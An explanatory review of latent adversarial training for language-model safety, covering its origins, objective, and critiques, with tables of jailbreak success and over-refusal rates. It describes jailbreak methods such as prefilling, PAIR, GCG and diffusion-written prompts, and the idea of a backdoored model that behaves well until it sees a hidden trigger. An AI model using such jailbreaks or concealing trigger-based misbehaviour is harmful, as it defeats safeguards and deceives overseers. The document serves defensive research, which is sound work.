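# Known limits and critiques of latent adversarial training for AI safety

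## How latent adversarial training works

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network, in recent work usually a large language model, on examples of good behavior while an optimization procedure disturbs the model's internal activations in the way that most damages that behavior. It aims to protect against failures that ordinary safety training leaves in place, including jailbreaks (inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests it normally refuses), backdoors (planted behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger) and hazardous knowledge that a developer wants the model to lose. LAT does not eliminate these failures, and some jailbreaks still work. It is also hard to choose which layers to disturb and by how much, and it is still a hypothesis that LAT removes the internal circuitry behind harmful behavior.

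### Activations, fine-tuning and adversarial training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these numbers, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed in between are the model's latent activations. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream for each position in the text. Every layer reads that vector and adds its result to it. LAT on language models usually disturbs the residual stream.

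Training sets the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on an existing model, for example on harmful requests paired with refusals. A model fine-tuned this way tends to refuse requests that resemble those in the data, but it may still answer the same requests when they are presented in an unusual form. In adversarial training, developers try to fix this by searching for inputs on which the model fails, training on those inputs, and repeating the process.

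This search takes a lot of compute for text, because tokens are discrete and a small step along a gradient does not lead from one word to another. *MixAT* (2025) distinguishes prompt-level attacks, which rephrase the whole request, from token-level attacks, which adjust individual tokens one after another until a harmful answer becomes likely. Training on either type covers only the kinds of attack that someone thought to run.

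### Where the idea came from

Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017) introduced an early version of LAT for computer vision in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*. They perturbed the activations in intermediate layers of image classifiers during training. They used stored gradients from one batch of images to perturb the next batch's activations, so they didn't need a separate search for perturbations. Their main goal was regularization, meaning better performance on images outside the training set, and they treated robustness to attack as a by-product.

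AI safety researchers arrived at a similar method from a different worry, that a model might behave well throughout training and then misbehave on an input no tester could have constructed. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example from Paul Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number whose factors nobody had published. The model would pass every test based on inputs, because the tester would have to factor the number first, but it could still fail once somebody published the factors.

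Christiano's remedy, which Hubinger develops, was to relax the adversary's task by letting it describe a situation (a "pseudo-input") without producing the actual input. This helps only if the adversary can easily find a bad pseudo-input when one exists, and the model can feasibly behave acceptably on every pseudo-input. Christiano also suggested letting the adversary directly control part of the model's internal computation.

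Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Latent Adversarial Training* develops this option. A "Surgeon" edits the activations of an "Agent", and training then adjusts the Agent to behave well despite the edits. In the factoring example, the Surgeon only has to find the internal switch that the factors would flip, not the factors themselves. A Surgeon with free control of the last layer could make any model output any word, so the post proposes keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it edit only a fraction of the activations, and capping the size of each edit.

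One reader objected that capping each activation separately could make the method fail. If the switch flips only when a single activation becomes very large, small edits to that activation won't flip it, and finding the right combination of small edits further upstream might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the combined size of the edits instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large edit or many small ones. The 2024 language-model papers use this kind of limit. But Jermyn held that LAT should run from the start of training because it cannot make a model safe once robust deception has developed, while the 2024 papers use it to fine-tune existing models.

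### Why disturb activations instead of inputs

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that a failure that is hard to provoke by searching through inputs may be easier to provoke by perturbing the model's internal representations. They reason that the space of possible inputs is vast and mostly irrelevant to the failure in question, while deeper in the network the model represents the concepts it uses in a more compressed and abstract form. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) stresses a practical advantage, which is that developers no longer have to generate large numbers of attack prompts, a process that is expensive and could never cover every attack.

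Casper and colleagues want the model to withstand inputs that developers did not foresee, such as new jailbreaks or unknown backdoor triggers. During training, latent attacks, which perturb the model's activations, stand in for those inputs. The researchers state that they are not defending against an attacker who can alter the activations directly, and that resistance to latent attacks is not their final goal. A model that withstands the training perturbations has therefore passed only a proxy test. The main test is whether it withstands real inputs of kinds absent from training.

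### The objective

Pick a layer and cut the model there. The part before the cut is a function *f*, which turns a text *x* into latent activations *f*(*x*). The part after it is a function *g*, which turns those activations into an output. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ so that *g*(*f*(*x*)) comes close to a desired output *y*, with a loss 𝓛 measuring the shortfall. LAT adds a perturbation δ at the cut:

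$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

For each training example, the inner step searches for the perturbation δ of length at most ε that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer step changes the weights to make that worst-case loss small. ε is called the perturbation budget, and the length is usually Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ). Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula, except that the perturbation is added to the input, inside *f*.

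Casper and colleagues used this untargeted form, in which the perturbation only has to raise the loss on the desired output. The method therefore needs no example of an input that triggers the failure. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range found in the unperturbed batch, to reduce the risk that the search would drift into an irrelevant part of the latent space.

### One round of targeted LAT

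*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposed targeted LAT, in which the perturbation is chosen to produce a specified bad output. Training against jailbreaks uses triples of a harmful prompt, a harmless completion *c*, such as a refusal, and a harmful completion *r* that complies with the request. P(*c*) and P(*r*) are the probabilities that the perturbed model assigns to the two completions.

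A round begins with the weights frozen. The attack looks for a δ that minimizes

$$-\log P(r) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P(c)\big)$$

which is small when the harmful completion is likely and the refusal is unlikely. The search method is projected gradient descent. It computes how the attack loss changes with each entry of δ, moves δ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and, if δ has grown longer than ε, shrinks it back to the permitted length. Then it repeats. In the implementation that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes, each round has 16 of these steps followed by 4 updates of the weights.

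Sheshadri and colleagues apply δ only at the prompt's token positions, because the attack and the defense use different completions of the same prompt and a perturbation tied to the tokens of one would not fit the other. Perturbing the prompt still influences the answer, since later positions in a transformer draw on earlier ones. In practice, they perturb several layers at once, each with its own budget.

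Next the perturbation stays fixed and the weights change. The defense loss is the attack loss with the two completions swapped:

$$-\log P(c) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P(r)\big)$$

Minimizing the loss makes the refusal likely and the harmful answer unlikely while the disturbance is in place. The second term levels off near zero once the harmful answer is improbable, so making that answer even less likely barely reduces the loss.

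On its own, this procedure would reward a model that refuses everything, so Sheshadri and colleagues add a loss on benign data (ordinary requests with helpful answers), which they always compute without perturbation. One version of this loss fine-tunes the model on the helpful answers. The other penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the model's predictions and those of a frozen copy of the original. They suggest that the KL version may preserve abilities better when the answers in the benign dataset are worse than what the model could already produce. Both versions protect behavior on the kinds of requests in the dataset, but give less assurance about other kinds.

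The same loop serves other purposes with different losses. To remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, Sheshadri and colleagues use a preference loss, which rewards the model for ranking a harmless response above a harmful one. The attack optimizes the same loss with the labels flipped. For unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge, the attack optimizes the perturbation to make the model predict hazardous text well, and the defense trains the model not to do so despite the perturbation. They also combine LAT with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a technique that pushes the activations on hazardous text toward a random vector. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses perturbations that push the model to agree with undesirable statements from a personality inventory, rather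 than to comply with harmful requests.

### Related methods

Embedding-space adversarial training perturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens, before the first layer. Xhonneux and colleagues set out a version for language models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that this method replaces the jailbreak prompts of ordinary adversarial training with perturbed embeddings, finds them quickly using projected gradient descent, and preserves general ability with a separate utility loss. The method is closely related to LAT, since the embeddings can count as the network's first latent state. Casper and colleagues use embedding-space training as the baseline for LAT on text, while Sheshadri and colleagues combine the two.

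Refusal-feature adversarial training perturbs the model's activations without a gradient search. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) average the activations over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference at each layer is a single direction, the "refusal feature", which earlier research had linked to whether a model refuses. During fine-tuning, they remove this feature from the activations of some harmful prompts and train the model to refuse anyway. They recompute the direction every few steps because the weights keep changing. This takes much less compute than a gradient search for every example, but it assumes that jailbreaks work mainly by suppressing this one feature. That is a stronger assumption than LAT makes, because LAT limits only the size of the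 perturbation and leaves its direction open.

### What a bounded search can miss

Casper and colleagues describe latent attacks as a relaxation of input attacks. A network's layers generally cannot produce every possible pattern of activations, so a latent perturbation can create states that no input would produce. They see this freedom as the source of LAT's promise, since it might help address failures that developers never found. But training may also devote effort to states that will never occur, and possibly make the model less useful as a result.

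In the strict mathematical sense, a relaxation enlarges the set of attacks, so a model that withstands the larger set also withstands the original one. This guarantee applies to LAT only if the activations that real attacks produce lie within ε of those from the known training prompts, which the training objective does not ensure. A jailbreak can recast a request as fiction or hide it in a long conversation, which may shift the activations by well over ε and adds token positions that were not perturbed in training. The inner search is also short and local, so it can miss the worst perturbation even within the permitted region.

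A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how training can miss a jailbreak when ε, the limit on the perturbation's size, is too small. Suppose the latent activation is a single number and the model refuses whenever it is above 0. A harmful prompt has an activation of 3 and a harmless one has −2. With ε = 2, the perturbation can lower the harmful prompt's activation only to 1. The model still refuses, so training has nothing to correct. A jailbreak that lowers the activation by 4 moves it to −1, and the model complies.

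With the budget raised to 6, the perturbation can push the harmful prompt down to −3, and the model is trained to refuse there too. If the threshold drops below −3, the model also refuses the harmless prompt at −2. Training can avoid this by changing *f* so that the two prompts, which start 5 apart, end up more than 6 apart. The loss on benign data encourages this change. For example, if the harmful prompt moves to 5, its worst case is −1, and a threshold at −1.5 separates it from the harmless prompt. It is an empirical question whether a real model can achieve this separation for every harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

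With the prompts in their original positions, a budget ε of at least 4 and less than 5 would have stopped this jailbreak but not the harmless prompt. A developer who has to set ε before seeing the jailbreak cannot know this range.

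## Jailbreaks that still succeed, and harmless requests refused

Sheshadri and colleagues provided the original evidence that targeted LAT stops jailbreaks by testing it on two Meta chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. After training that included LAT, every attack they measured on Llama-3-8B succeeded less than 7% of the time, and the model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. Researchers who later tested other attacks and other harmless requests found jailbreaks that usually work and many more refusals of harmless requests.

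### The original experiment

The team compared ordinary refusal training, which uses no perturbations, with a combination of refusal training, embedding-space adversarial training and LAT. They ran six attacks. The simplest sends the harmful request unchanged. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, based on the target's replies. AutoPrompt and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search for strings of tokens that make a harmful answer likely. The last attack combines GCG with a long prompt of examples of compliance. StrongREJECT, a grader that runs on GPT-4o, judged whether each attack succeeded.

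| Llama-3-8B, % | Undefended | Refusal training | Combination with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

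Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement on every attack except PAIR, which succeeded more often after it. The Llama-3 results also do not separate the effect of LAT from that of embedding-space training. On Llama-2-7B, embedding-space training without LAT cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 27.7% to 4.3%. LAT's own contribution is therefore smaller than a comparison with the undefended model suggests.

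The combination needed about nine times the compute of refusal training, while R2D2, a defense that generates GCG attacks throughout training, needed more than 6,500 times the compute of refusal training.

Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand, although they describe the Llama-3 model as relatively difficult to break. They also warn that in some cases most of the successes flagged by the StrongREJECT grader may have been false alarms, so the true rates would be lower. The HarmBench grader produced much higher rates. With it, the PAIR attack had a 54.0% success rate against the undefended Llama-3-8B, compared with 8.9% under StrongREJECT. Both graders showed similar trends across the defenses. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons of success rates between papers.

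### More attacks and borderline prompts

Chen and colleagues trained three models with targeted LAT as a baseline for their own method in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, so the results may understate what LAT can do. The attack figures below are mean StrongREJECT scores on a scale of 0 to 100. They are not success rates, because the score also reflects how harmful each answer is.

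| Undefended → targeted LAT | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 29.79 → 4.54 | 49.94 → 6.90 | 63.34 → 9.73 |
| TAP (tree search over rewritten prompts) | 21.20 → 7.82 | 34.31 → 17.74 | 65.49 → 19.27 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 3.04 → 1.12 | 38.81 → 6.92 | 74.67 → 7.40 |
| GPTFuzz (altered jailbreak templates) | 11.44 → 2.54 | 25.68 → 7.55 | 51.34 → 9.58 |
| Few-shot | 12.16 → 6.75 | 18.27 → 5.78 | 40.59 → 9.10 |
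| Multilingual | 9.97 → 4.21 | 15.78 → 6.42 | 34.48 → 11.26 |
| Code-based | 22.34 → 19.24 | 23.34 → 19.87 | 25.87 → 22.81 |
| OR-Bench refusals, % | 9.97 → 38.44 | 5.58 → 21.51 | 1.21 → 4.67 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, % | 50 → 46.31 | 50 → 47.47 | 50 → 47.02 |
| Academic benchmarks, % | 63.9 → 61.9 | 79.4 → 75.1 | 58.1 → 56.8 |

LAT cut most attack scores by more than half, but it barely affected the attack that presents the request as code. General ability fell modestly. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of the undefended version, so 50% means no change. The academic benchmarks cover science questions, school mathematics and truthfulness.

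Refusals rose much more. After LAT, Llama-3-8B refused more than a third of the prompts in OR-Bench, which are harmless but close in meaning to harmful ones. However, the exact percentages need an independent check, because the refusal rate after LAT is 3.86 times the undefended rate on all three models, to within rounding. Each of the three other baselines in the same comparison also has a constant multiple (about 3.00, 3.24 and 2.75), while the researchers' own method does not. Separate measurements on three models would be very unlikely to agree this closely.

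In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B on 130 OR-Bench prompts. The undefended model refused 10.0% of them, and the model trained with targeted LAT refused 44.6%. For the undefended Mistral-7B, they reported 22.5%, while Chen and colleagues reported 1.21%, which suggests that the choice of prompts and the method of classifying answers strongly affect the results.

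Yi and colleagues also show how much attack results depend on which harmful requests are tested. They used an adaptive attack, which refines a prompt template by random search. Against the same LAT-trained model, it succeeded on 12.9% of requests from HarmBench and 67.0% from AdvBench, another standard set. Against the undefended model, it succeeded on 91.8% and 76.0%, respectively.

### Why the first test found so few refusals

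Sheshadri and colleagues used harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of their harmful ones. The undefended Llama-3-8B answered all of these, but it refused about a tenth of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. The GPT-4 set therefore probably contains few borderline requests, which are the ones a more cautious model would start refusing first.

The teams also detected refusals differently. The original team searched answers for stock refusal phrases, which misses answers that avoid the question in other words. Yi and colleagues had a language model classify the answers and counted indirect refusals as well. But the choice of prompts can produce a large gap even when the detection method stays the same. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a gap for two related defenses, using keyword matching throughout. After refusal training, Llama-2-7B complied with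 96.6% of everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset but only 30% of prompts from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. After embedding-space adversarial training, the figures were 95.9% and 20%. The undefended model complied with 99.3% and 72%.

Chen and colleagues also trained their LAT models differently from the original, using their own harmful prompts and training only a small set of added weights. But the original also refuses many harmless prompts. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested the Llama-3-8B model that the LAT team had released. It complied with 44.4% of XSTest prompts, compared with 66.0% for the undefended model. Differences in training therefore cannot explain the whole gap, and the 99.8% figure gives little assurance about borderline requests.

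### Losses in other abilities

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* includes LAT as a baseline on four models and reports much larger losses on some of them. The paper's safety score is 100 minus the mean StrongREJECT score. On Llama-3.1-8B, LAT raised safety from 67.5 to 99.8, but MMLU fell from 68.2 to 58.7, the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 84.5 to 17.4, and fluency fell from 99.8 to 31.6. The researchers rated fluency on answers to harmful requests. A clear refusal would have been fluent, so this model probably often produced garbled text instead. The 99.8 for safety is less impressive because garbled text also counts as safe.

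Qwen-2.5-7B lost just 3.7 points on IFEval and 1.6 on MMLU, but its safety score rose only from 53.3 to 79.5. On Gemma-2-9B, IFEval fell from 81.1 to 25.7 while MMLU fell by less than two points. MMLU, one of the main checks in the first LAT experiment, can therefore stay stable while instruction following gets much worse. The study used the same perturbation budget for all four models, and choosing one for each model might have done less harm.

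### One harmful target covers few kinds of behavior

Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining jailbreaks to targeted LAT's use of a fixed harmful answer, which is usually plain compliance with the request. Real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code, hypothetical scenarios and answers in other languages.

Their alternative needs no harmful answers. It learns a set of *K* directions (64 in the main experiments) and adds each in turn to the activations at an early layer. For direction *k*, it records the average shift *c*<sub>*k*</sub> that this causes at a deeper layer over a batch of harmful prompts. The shifts form the columns of a matrix *C*, and the search maximizes the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This norm obeys

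$$\|C\|_* \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|c_k\|_2$$

with equality only if the shifts are all at right angles to one another. The objective therefore rewards shifts that are large and that differ from one another. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts under every direction while its answers to harmless prompts stay close to the original ones.

On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the code-based score to 8.32, compared with 19.24 for targeted LAT, and the other two models improved by a similar amount. Some of the learned directions made the model answer in code, which fits the explanation. Llama refused 19.52% of OR-Bench prompts, about half the rate with LAT but still twice the rate with no defense.

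An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B tested the explanation more directly. The researchers trained the model with no adversary, with one direction aimed at a fixed target, with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 learned directions, and with all 512. One direction gave some protection, 64 gave much more, and 512 gave no more than 64. They conclude that the variety of directions matters and the number does not. The design doesn't fully support this, because going from one direction to 64 increased both number and variety. Training with 64 similar directions would have separated the two effects. The single direction also came from a different objective, which further confounds the comparison.

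The multilingual results fit the explanation less well. Targeted LAT cut the multilingual score by more than half on all three models, although the explanation implies that a fixed target would not cover answers in other languages. Narrow targets are a plausible cause of the failure on code, but they do not predict which other attacks will succeed.

### A small set of prompts covers little of natural language

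Hu and colleagues look at the training prompts instead of the target answers. They distinguish two quantities:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(x_i + \delta, y_i; \theta), \qquad R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

The empirical robust risk, *R*<sub>emp</sub>, is the average worst-case loss over the *n* examples in the training set, where Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. The population robust risk, *R*<sub>pop</sub>, is the same average over the whole distribution *q* of natural language. A better search for perturbations improves the maximum inside each formula, but it does not help with prompts far from every training example. Rewording a request in the past tense or translating it may be enough to produce such a prompt.

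Researchers tested the released LAT model on 100 harmful behaviors. The GCG attack succeeded on 9% of them and the PAIR attack on 15%. Random changes to spelling and capitalization, which succeeded on 99% for the undefended model, never worked. But prompts written by a diffusion language model succeeded on 94%, close to the 98% for the undefended model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can take a harmful answer and propose prompts that would naturally come before it. The 94% is the share of behaviors for which at least one of many candidate prompts worked, not the share of prompts that worked.

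Their fix, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion model to write training prompts, keeps those that work against the undefended model, and applies embedding-space adversarial training to them. On Llama-3-8B trained with DAT, diffusion-written attacks succeeded on 32% of behaviors. At least one attack of any type worked on 36%, compared with 94% for LAT. XSTest compliance was 46.4%, about the same as LAT's, so DAT improved robustness without restoring the lost compliance.

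The fairest test of whether the training prompts matter compares DAT with embedding-space training on ordinary prompts, since the two use the same algorithm and number of weight updates. Diffusion-written attacks broke the ordinary version on 88% of behaviors. With DAT, raising the number of generated prompts per behavior from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate from 54% to 22%. These results support the claim, but the attacks and the training prompts came from the same kind of generator, so the gain may partly reflect training on one style of attack. DAT was not consistently better against other attacks. PAIR's success rate fell from 13% to 8%, while GCG's rose from 4% to 8%.

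Another ablation supports the same conclusion. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on the 16 least effective generated prompts per behavior, it withstood diffusion-written attacks on 39% of behaviors. Training on the 16 most effective raised this to 78%, at equal compliance with harmless prompts. They take this as evidence that training must cover the prompts most likely to precede harmful answers. But they chose the prompts by effectiveness against the target model, so the result could also mean that successful attacks make better training data. Perturbations were still necessary, since a model trained on the generated prompts without them failed on 88% of behaviors when the attacker varied spelling and capitalization.

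The team also proves that, if the loss never exceeds *M* in absolute value and the generator's prompts differ from natural ones by at most η on average (in total variation distance), the risk that DAT minimizes is within 2*M*η of the population risk. This is a reason to seek better generators, though nobody knows how large η is for a real one.

Chen and colleagues ran DAT as a baseline, which partly tests the two explanations against each other. DAT's code-based score on Llama-3-8B was 18.96, almost the same as LAT's 19.24. Varied perturbations largely fixed that failure, but wider coverage of prompts did not. Chen and colleagues did not try diffusion-written prompts on their own model, so it is unclear whether varied perturbations would close the gap that Hu and colleagues found. The two explanations probably describe different weaknesses.

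### Calibration against over-refusal

Yi and colleagues examined what happens inside a model when it starts to refuse harmless prompts. Before adversarial training, harmless prompts that sound harmful had activations close to those of ordinary harmless prompts. After training against the removal of refusal features, their activations lay between those of the harmless and harmful groups. This shift toward the harmful side differs from the earlier one-dimensional example, in which the refusal threshold moved past a harmless prompt.

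Their method, LATPC, adds a correction while the model is in use. At each layer, a linear classifier with weights *w* and bias *b* estimates the probability that activation *h* belongs to a harmless prompt that merely sounds harmful. If the estimate exceeds a low threshold *P*<sub>0</sub>, the system makes the smallest change that brings it down to the threshold:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \frac{\operatorname{logit}(P_0) - (w \cdot h + b)}{\|w\|}\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

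Here logit(*P*<sub>0</sub>) is the classifier score that corresponds to probability *P*<sub>0</sub>. The table gives the results under the adaptive attack, without and with this correction.

| Without → with calibration, % | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench refusals | 52.3 → 36.2 | 83.1 → 45.0 | 48.5 → 33.1 |
| Attack success | 67.9 → 13.8 | 10.7 → 26.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

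Refusals fell on all three models, which supports the idea that displaced activations cause some of them. (The paper's main comparison gives 26.2% for the calibrated Llama model, not 36.2%.) Refusal rates still stayed well above the undefended models' 10.0%, 22.5% and 13.1%, so either the correction is incomplete or something else also contributes. The team applied the correction only to models trained with their own refusal-feature attack, and it might work differently after targeted LAT.

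On Mistral, the attack succeeded more than twice as often, which Yi and colleagues attribute to that model's weaker safety training. The classifier's design may also contribute. The classifier is trained to tell harmless prompts that sound harmful from ordinary harmless ones, and its training data includes no truly harmful prompts. A disguised harmful request could therefore trigger the same correction and be moved toward the harmless side. This cannot explain the result on Llama, where a step meant to reduce refusals also made the attack much less successful.

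## Choice of layer and perturbation size, backdoors, and model scale

The jailbreak and refusal rates in the previous section come from models trained with particular layers and perturbation sizes. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than adversarial training on inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the dataset, the layers and the perturbation budget ε influenced their results, and that mixing in ordinary fine-tuning was key to stable training.

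### What the budget measures

ε is a length in the units of the model's activations, and those units differ from layer to layer and from model to model. As layers add to the residual stream, its vectors usually grow longer with depth. Most current models rescale the vector before a layer reads it, which means that the perturbation's effect depends on its size relative to the vector. Suppose ε is 2. If the activation vector has length 10, the perturbation can turn it by up to 12 degrees. If the vector has length 100, the same perturbation can turn it by only about 1 degree.

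Studies can also differ in whether they limit the perturbation's length at each token position or across the whole prompt. With a limit of 2 at each of 100 positions, the combined perturbation can reach a length of 20.

Individual neurons also have different typical ranges. Casper and colleagues tried a normalized distance that allows for this, but it made no clear difference to their results. They concede that the perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. The main problem is that the right size depends on jailbreaks the developer has not yet seen, and better units would not solve that.

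In embedding-space adversarial training, the same perturbation budget can affect models very differently. Fu and Wang, in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models with a budget of 0.05. On Mistral-7B, training reduced the GCG attack's success rate from 74.6% to 7.4%, but it also reduced the model's win rate against a fixed reference model from 91.0% to 15.8%. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6%, and the win rate fell only from 91.1% to 77.1%. The two models differ in many ways besides embedding scale, so the size of the budget relative to that scale may not explain the whole difference.

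### Settings in published work

Casper and colleagues perturbed one layer, the fourth of 32 in Llama-2-7B. They chose it by trying several layers and looking for good performance both with and without attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than from one, and settled on four spaced evenly through the network. They chose the perturbation budget by a sweep in every experiment. They also found that untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

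The published results are somewhat optimistic because they come from sweeps over many settings. Casper and colleagues report that LAT "in the optimal layer" usually beats adversarial training on inputs, and they compare the best tradeoffs found across many perturbation sizes and training checkpoints. A developer has to pick one model and can compare candidates only on known attacks.

Researchers in 2026 used a wide range of settings. Assogba and colleagues used a budget of 6 for all four models in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He used a budget of 2 to train models to answer questions about documents without revealing private details from them. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues searched for the best layer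 and budget for three models that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Study | Model | Layers perturbed | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 4 | several values |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreaks | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | 8, 16, 24, 30 | chosen by sweep |
| Assogba and colleagues | four models, 2–9 billion parameters | embedding, 8, 16, 24 | 6 |
| Duddu and He | Gemma-2-9B | 8, 19, 29, 38 | 2 |
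| Duddu and He | OLMo-2-7B | 6, 14, 22, 29 | 2 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1.0 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | 8 | 1.5 |
| He and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 0.5 |

The best budget varied threefold among the three classifiers, even though the task and training method were the same. Layer numbers don't transfer well either. Layer 24 is near the end of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B but only a little past the middle of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. Duddu and He avoided this problem by placing perturbations at roughly fixed fractions of each model's depth.

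The two groups that used perturbation budgets of 6 and 2 both trained Gemma-2-9B, but for different tasks, at mostly different layers, and for 500 steps in one case and 60 in the other. Each of these choices affects how much LAT changes a model, so the difference in budgets does not show that one group's training was three times as strong.

Duddu and He's results also show that the same LAT configuration can have opposite effects on different models. In one test, they asked models indirectly for private details from a database, for example by requesting a description or a spelling. With LAT alone, the share of answers that repeated a private detail word for word fell from 100% to 11% on OLMo-2-7B and from 94% to 23% on Ministral-8B, but rose from 61% to 89% on Gemma-2-9B. The full system, which adds a second model to check and rewrite the answers, brought Gemma's rate down to 5%.

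Results also varied between runs. For Ministral-8B on the same test, the standard deviation over five runs was 19 percentage points after LAT, up from 2 before. Random sampling of the models' answers accounts for some of this variation, but the answers were sampled at random before LAT too.

### Late layers

He et al. offer one of the few general rules about layer choice, to avoid very late layers. Their method, LAT-ReFT, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to the activations at one layer. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded much more often when this correction was near the end of the network than when it was in the early or middle layers. They reason that by the late layers, the perturbation has spread too far for a small correction to remove it.

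This rule is about where the defense sits, while the settings in the table are about where the adversary acts. Standard LAT can change weights throughout the network, so it has no single defense layer. The finding therefore does not show that Sheshadri and colleagues were wrong to perturb layer 30 of 32. Jermyn's advice to keep the adversary away from the last few layers is more relevant to that choice.

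The evidence also comes from a classifier, which computes its label from the activation at the last token. An attack succeeds if it flips that label. A chat model produces hundreds of tokens, and an attack can take effect at any of them, so the best place for a correction might differ. He and colleagues leave tests on text generation to future work.

Results on their other classification tasks varied widely with the kind of input. Standard LAT cut GCG's success rate on Pythia-1.4B from 97% to 14% for film reviews, but only from 92% to 88% for checking whether two passwords match. The password prompts are 12 to 20 tokens long and the attack adds 10 more, so it changes a much larger share of the text. He and colleagues suggest that latent training in general transfers poorly to attacks this large relative to the prompt.

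### Does a larger budget help?

Fu and Wang prove a theorem that seems to favor large budgets. They study a simplified transformer without the usual nonlinear functions. Its prompt contains *N* worked examples of a linear rule, and it has to apply the rule to a new input. During training, an adversary perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε each. Afterwards, an attacker changes the last *M* examples themselves by up to ρ each. The expected error under this attack, *R*, satisfies

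$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The σ<sub>*i*</sub> are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest. A larger ε increases the denominator, so the bound falls. Fu and Wang argue that this explains why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks made of ordinary text.

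Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found in a sweep of perturbation strength that overly strong perturbations made a model less robust and raised refusals. The rise in refusals is compatible with the theorem, as a simple case of Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model shows. Take one-dimensional inputs with variance 1, an embedding that leaves them unchanged, and a large number of examples. The model's prediction is then approximately

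$$\hat{y} \;\approx\; \frac{y}{1 + \epsilon^2}$$

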